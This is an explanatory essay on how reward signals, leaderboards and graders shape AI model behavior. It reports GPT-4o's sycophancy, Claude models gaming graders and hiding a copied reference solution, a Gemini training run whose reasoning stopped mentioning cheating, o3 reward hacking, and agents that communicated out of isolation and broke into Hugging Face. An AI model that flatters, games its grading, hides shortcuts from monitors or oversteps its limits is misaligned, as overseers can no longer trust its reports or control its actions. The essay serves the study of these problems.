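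OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models much as described at the start, except that it combines several reward signals. They cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was a sensible addition, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. Other changes involved fresher data and the model's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

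OpenAI hasn't published the weights of its signals, but a made-up example shows how a modest change in them could do this even if the users and their tastes stayed the same. Suppose the primary signal subtracts 0.3 points for empty praise and the thumbs signal adds 0.5. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the total weight, empty praise still lowers the total reward by 0.06 points. At 40%, it raises the reward by 0.02. With a KL penalty of 0.05, the best policy under the first weighting would cut the odds of empty praise by 70%, and the best policy under the second would raise them by half.

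OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model's behavior generally looked good, but none of those it used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the evaluations and A/B test were favorable.

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. It relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it measured much the same approval that had just been added to the reward. If users rate praise too highly, a model trained on their ratings will do well in such a test partly because of that error. OpenAI therefore used users' approval twice, first to train the model and then to decide whether to release it. The expert testers were more independent, so their vague complaint deserved more weight than OpenAI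 gave it.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. User feedback was among the signals that revealed the problem. Someone may reward a single compliment and still object to constant flattery. OpenAI has since promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy before launches, and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when A/B test results look good. The last promise seems the most useful, because it doesn't depend on users noticing that they are being flattered.

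The episode is evidence about training, and it fits the market comparison well because OpenAI's explanation doesn't require GPT-4o to have known about the thumbs signal or wanted approval. OpenAI published no test of whether it did. The account is also an early assessment. OpenAI didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much of the flattery that signal caused, or whether the other changes would have caused it on their own.

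### Developers competing for votes

Developers also compete for people's approval directly. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, a visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings by assuming, as is done when fitting a reward model, that the chance of winning depends on the difference between two scores. A high rank brings publicity, so developers have a commercial reason to find out what voters like. This is close to a literal market, with companies as sellers and voters as customers.

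*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies in this competition could privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. This is best-of-N selection among whole models, so it is also subject to the optimizer's curse. If 27 versions were equally good and their ratings had independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top rating would be about 20 points too high.

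New votes would eventually remove an advantage that came from luck, but not one that came from suiting voters' weaknesses, because new voters would share them. Meta's results suggest more than luck. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower when the site tested it.

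Companies can also learn from the votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the leaderboard, while 83 open-weight models had received about 30% between them. In their experiment, adding such data to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on a related benchmark. However, a language model judges that benchmark, so the experiment didn't measure how many human votes the training would have won. The leaderboard's operators disputed several of the paper's claims.

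The operators have also adjusted the evaluator. In 2024, after finding that longer answers and heavier formatting attract votes, they introduced ratings that correct for both. But the correction covers only features someone thought to measure, and a charming tone is harder to quantify than length or formatting.

The developers in this market know they are competing for votes and do so deliberately, but none of this is evidence about any intent in the models.

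### Signs of a grader inside Claude

To learn about a model's aims, researchers have to look at its reasoning or its internal activity. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) describes both. The company found cases during training in which the model speculated about a grader that nobody had mentioned. Most were in tasks where the model operated a computer through its screen. There were some clues that this wasn't ordinary use, such as a bare machine with one working application, but nothing clearly indicated a test.

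In one case, an early version of the model had to add a post to a business's social media scheduler. To decide whether to include a signature, it listed what the grader would probably look for and checked its draft against that list. In another case, the user asked it to publish a lesson automatically on a date that had already passed. The model considered whether the grader's clock might show an earlier date, when it could have asked the user what to do.

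This looks more like evaluation-child than value-child. The model treats the request as evidence about what someone will check, and Anthropic was concerned that it seemed to put appearing to succeed ahead of succeeding. But these are selected transcripts from early in training, and Anthropic found no clear cases of such open reasoning in the finished model. Claude Opus 4.8 also misled users about its work less often than earlier models did. In one test, models summarized a record of coding work that had partly failed. Opus 4.8 left out the important failures 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview.

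A model might also think about its grader without writing anything down. Anthropic looked for this with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into a short description in English. The researchers sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, took 50 random tokens from each, and had a version of Claude judge whether the descriptions concerned a grader. In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions concerned a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. In 0.5% of all episodes, the model seemed to be adapting its behavior to game the grader. The prompt mentioned grading in some of these episodes, which makes them less surprising.

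The 5% figure could be too low or too high. If the model represented a grader on 1% of an episode's tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss it about 60% of the time. But if a single description were enough to flag an episode, and the tool wrongly mentioned a grader on one token in a thousand, those errors alone would flag 4.9% of episodes. Anthropic has some evidence from other experiments that the descriptions aren't simply made up, but it doesn't trust the method to give precise rates.

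Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June. Anthropic sorted its coding tasks by how easily a model could exploit the language model that graded them. In the tasks at high risk of exploitation, it found more signs that the model was representing a grader. Most of these signs seemed to reflect a passive belief that the work would be graded. Signs of exploitation appeared almost only in the high-risk tasks.

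A second method supported these findings. The researchers recorded the model's activity on the words "The Assistant is writing code:" and on variants that mentioned training and grading, then calculated the difference between the two. The model's activity during real tasks resembled this difference more closely in the high-risk tasks, and more closely still in the episodes that the first method had flagged. A third method, which breaks a model's activity into many features, did not detect grader awareness.

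Signs that the model represented a grader also became more common as training went on, which is consistent with the contrastive tests on o3. The increase was larger for the passive kind. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes than the tools that examined its internal activity.

### What changed when Anthropic suppressed the grader

A model can represent a grader without the representation affecting its behavior. To test whether it did, Anthropic weakened the activity pattern associated with grading while the model worked on a sample of the high-risk coding tasks. Anthropic kept the intervention mild enough that output quality hardly suffered.

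The model less often presented minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. Its reward for behavior also fell, most of all when the researchers suppressed the pattern tied most specifically to exploiting a judge's stylistic preferences. The content of its solutions seemed to change much less, although the researchers didn't measure this. A teacher who tidies the classroom for an inspector but gives the usual lesson would produce a similar result.

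This is stronger evidence about the policy than a suggestive transcript, because the behavior changed when the researchers intervened. It also fits the market comparison. The three habits seem to be the kind of presentation that a language model grader overrates, and the researchers doubted that they were desirable. Training may have selected for the habits first and produced the representation of the grader later, or the model may have worked out what its grader would reward. We can't tell which from the experiment, because it examined a model that already had both the habits and the representation.

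When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the habits became less common and the model's reward fell, but signs that the model represented a grader declined only modestly. Something else in the original prompts, besides the grader, must therefore encourage them. Turner's view of reward would lead us to expect this, since training strengthens whatever was active when the model was rewarded, and the wording of a typical training prompt was always present.

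In transcripts of Anthropic's own staff using the model for coding, the researchers found few signs that it was representing a grader. Users would therefore see less of the presentation meant to please one, but a desirable behavior could also fade if the model had learned it to satisfy graders. Anthropic names this as one of its two concerns. The other is that exploiting graders might make a model generally more willing to break the spirit of a task. The company saw no serious increase in misconduct when it suppressed the representation. It notes that a direct test would strengthen the representation and look for more exploitation, but it didn't run one.

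When Anthropic suppressed patterns in Claude Opus 4.8 associated with being under evaluation, the model deceived people, left out important facts and cooperated with misuse somewhat more often. This would be troubling if the model behaved well only because it suspected a test, but part of the effect may be damage from the intervention. Suppressing unrelated patterns also made the model behave worse, though usually by less, and every intervention degraded its output to some extent.

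In one transcript, Claude Mythos 5 discovers that a machine is about to dispense warfarin, a blood thinner, at ten times the normal dose, with no pharmacist on duty. The model calls the situation a classic safety test, thinks about the correct behavior for the evaluation, and decides to raise the alarm without changing the prescription. Someone who cared only about the patient might do the same, so the model's good behavior is weak evidence of what motivated it.

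In another transcript, a coding agent found the finished reference solution in its project's history, where nothing forbade it from looking, and copied a choice from it. It justified the choice to the user as good engineering and didn't mention the reference. The translated descriptions of its internal activity suggested that it was trying to make the choice look like more than an attempt to match the grader. Researchers found this case because a probe meant to detect boredom flagged it, so the case doesn't show how often such things happen.

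All of this evidence comes from Anthropic examining its own products, often with other versions of the same model as judges. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis because they don't have the training episodes. The study of Claude Fable 5 also used a version that differs in important ways from the released model. However, Anthropic published unflattering results and explained why they might be wrong.

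### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

Google's newest evidence concerns reasoning text, which researchers often use to judge a model's motives. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the model didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, but that in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. Those attempts are only weak evidence about the model's aims, since gaming can be a learned trick.

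The more informative result came from a small training run that wasn't part of any model Google released. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the course of training, words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. Among the cases where the model cheated, the share in which it didn't mention cheating rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

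If cheating itself also rose by 26%, there would be 126 cases at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent cases would have quadrupled, from 11 to about 46, while openly discussed cases would have fallen by only a tenth, from 89 to about 80. The estimate is rough, because Google counted signs of cheating rather than confirmed cases, but it suggests that the penalty mostly changed how the model wrote about its shortcuts.

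In a similar Google run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning. So the penalty likely caused the decline, rather than a general tendency for reasoning to get terser during training.

The market comparison explains the result without assuming that the model planned to deceive. Once the reasoning affects the score, it becomes part of the product. Reasoning that leads to the same shortcut without using an incriminating word loses fewer points, so training makes it more common. The model may also have learned to hide something it knew it was doing, but the figures can be explained without this. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

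The result makes evidence about motives harder to interpret, because a developer who saw less talk of cheating would have concluded that the model was improving. A model may also be able to control its reasoning text without such training. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be better at this than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because a benchmark for it didn't exist yet.

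Reading a model's internal activity avoids some of these problems as long as training doesn't reward the model for how that activity looks. Anthropic reports that it never used the readings directly as a training signal, though it sometimes changed its training to fix problems the readings had revealed. That is much weaker pressure than Google's accidental penalty. Still, if a company keeps changing its training until an alarm stops, it may select for models that don't set off the alarm.

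### Agents that wanted to know how they would score

METR, an organization that tests AI models independently, has seen models exploit their scoring outside developers' training. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), it reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1% of its attempts at a larger set of software tasks. METR thought this might be because o3 could see the scoring code in the first set. METR also asked o3 ten times whether a user would want this kind of cheating, and it answered no every time. Ignorance of the user's wishes therefore can't explain the cheating, although a model can have a habit it knows is unwelcome.

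A larger incident followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated with one another, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation would score them, rather than stealing the answers.

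This is more direct evidence about the policy's aims than anything in the GPT-4o episode. These agents apparently had a notion of an evaluator and went to great lengths to get information they lacked about it. The market comparison can explain why training would produce agents that care about scores, but it doesn't describe how they then planned toward a goal, as a person would.

Even so, an agent might want to know the scoring rules for several reasons. Students ask how an essay will be marked to get a high grade, or to answer an ambiguous question properly. An agent that wanted influence after its release would also want to know how it was being scored. The extreme measures these agents took make it less plausible that they only wanted to do the task as intended, since they should then have respected the limits that came with it. But these measures don't show whether the agents wanted the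 score for its own sake.

As evidence, the incident is closer to a single observation of a group than to 700 separate decisions. Copies of a model share tendencies, and these copies could read one another's messages, so an idea that occurred to one could spread to hundreds. METR also had to interpret what the agents wrote, and written reasoning can omit a motive or give a misleading one.

In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after that summer's disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.
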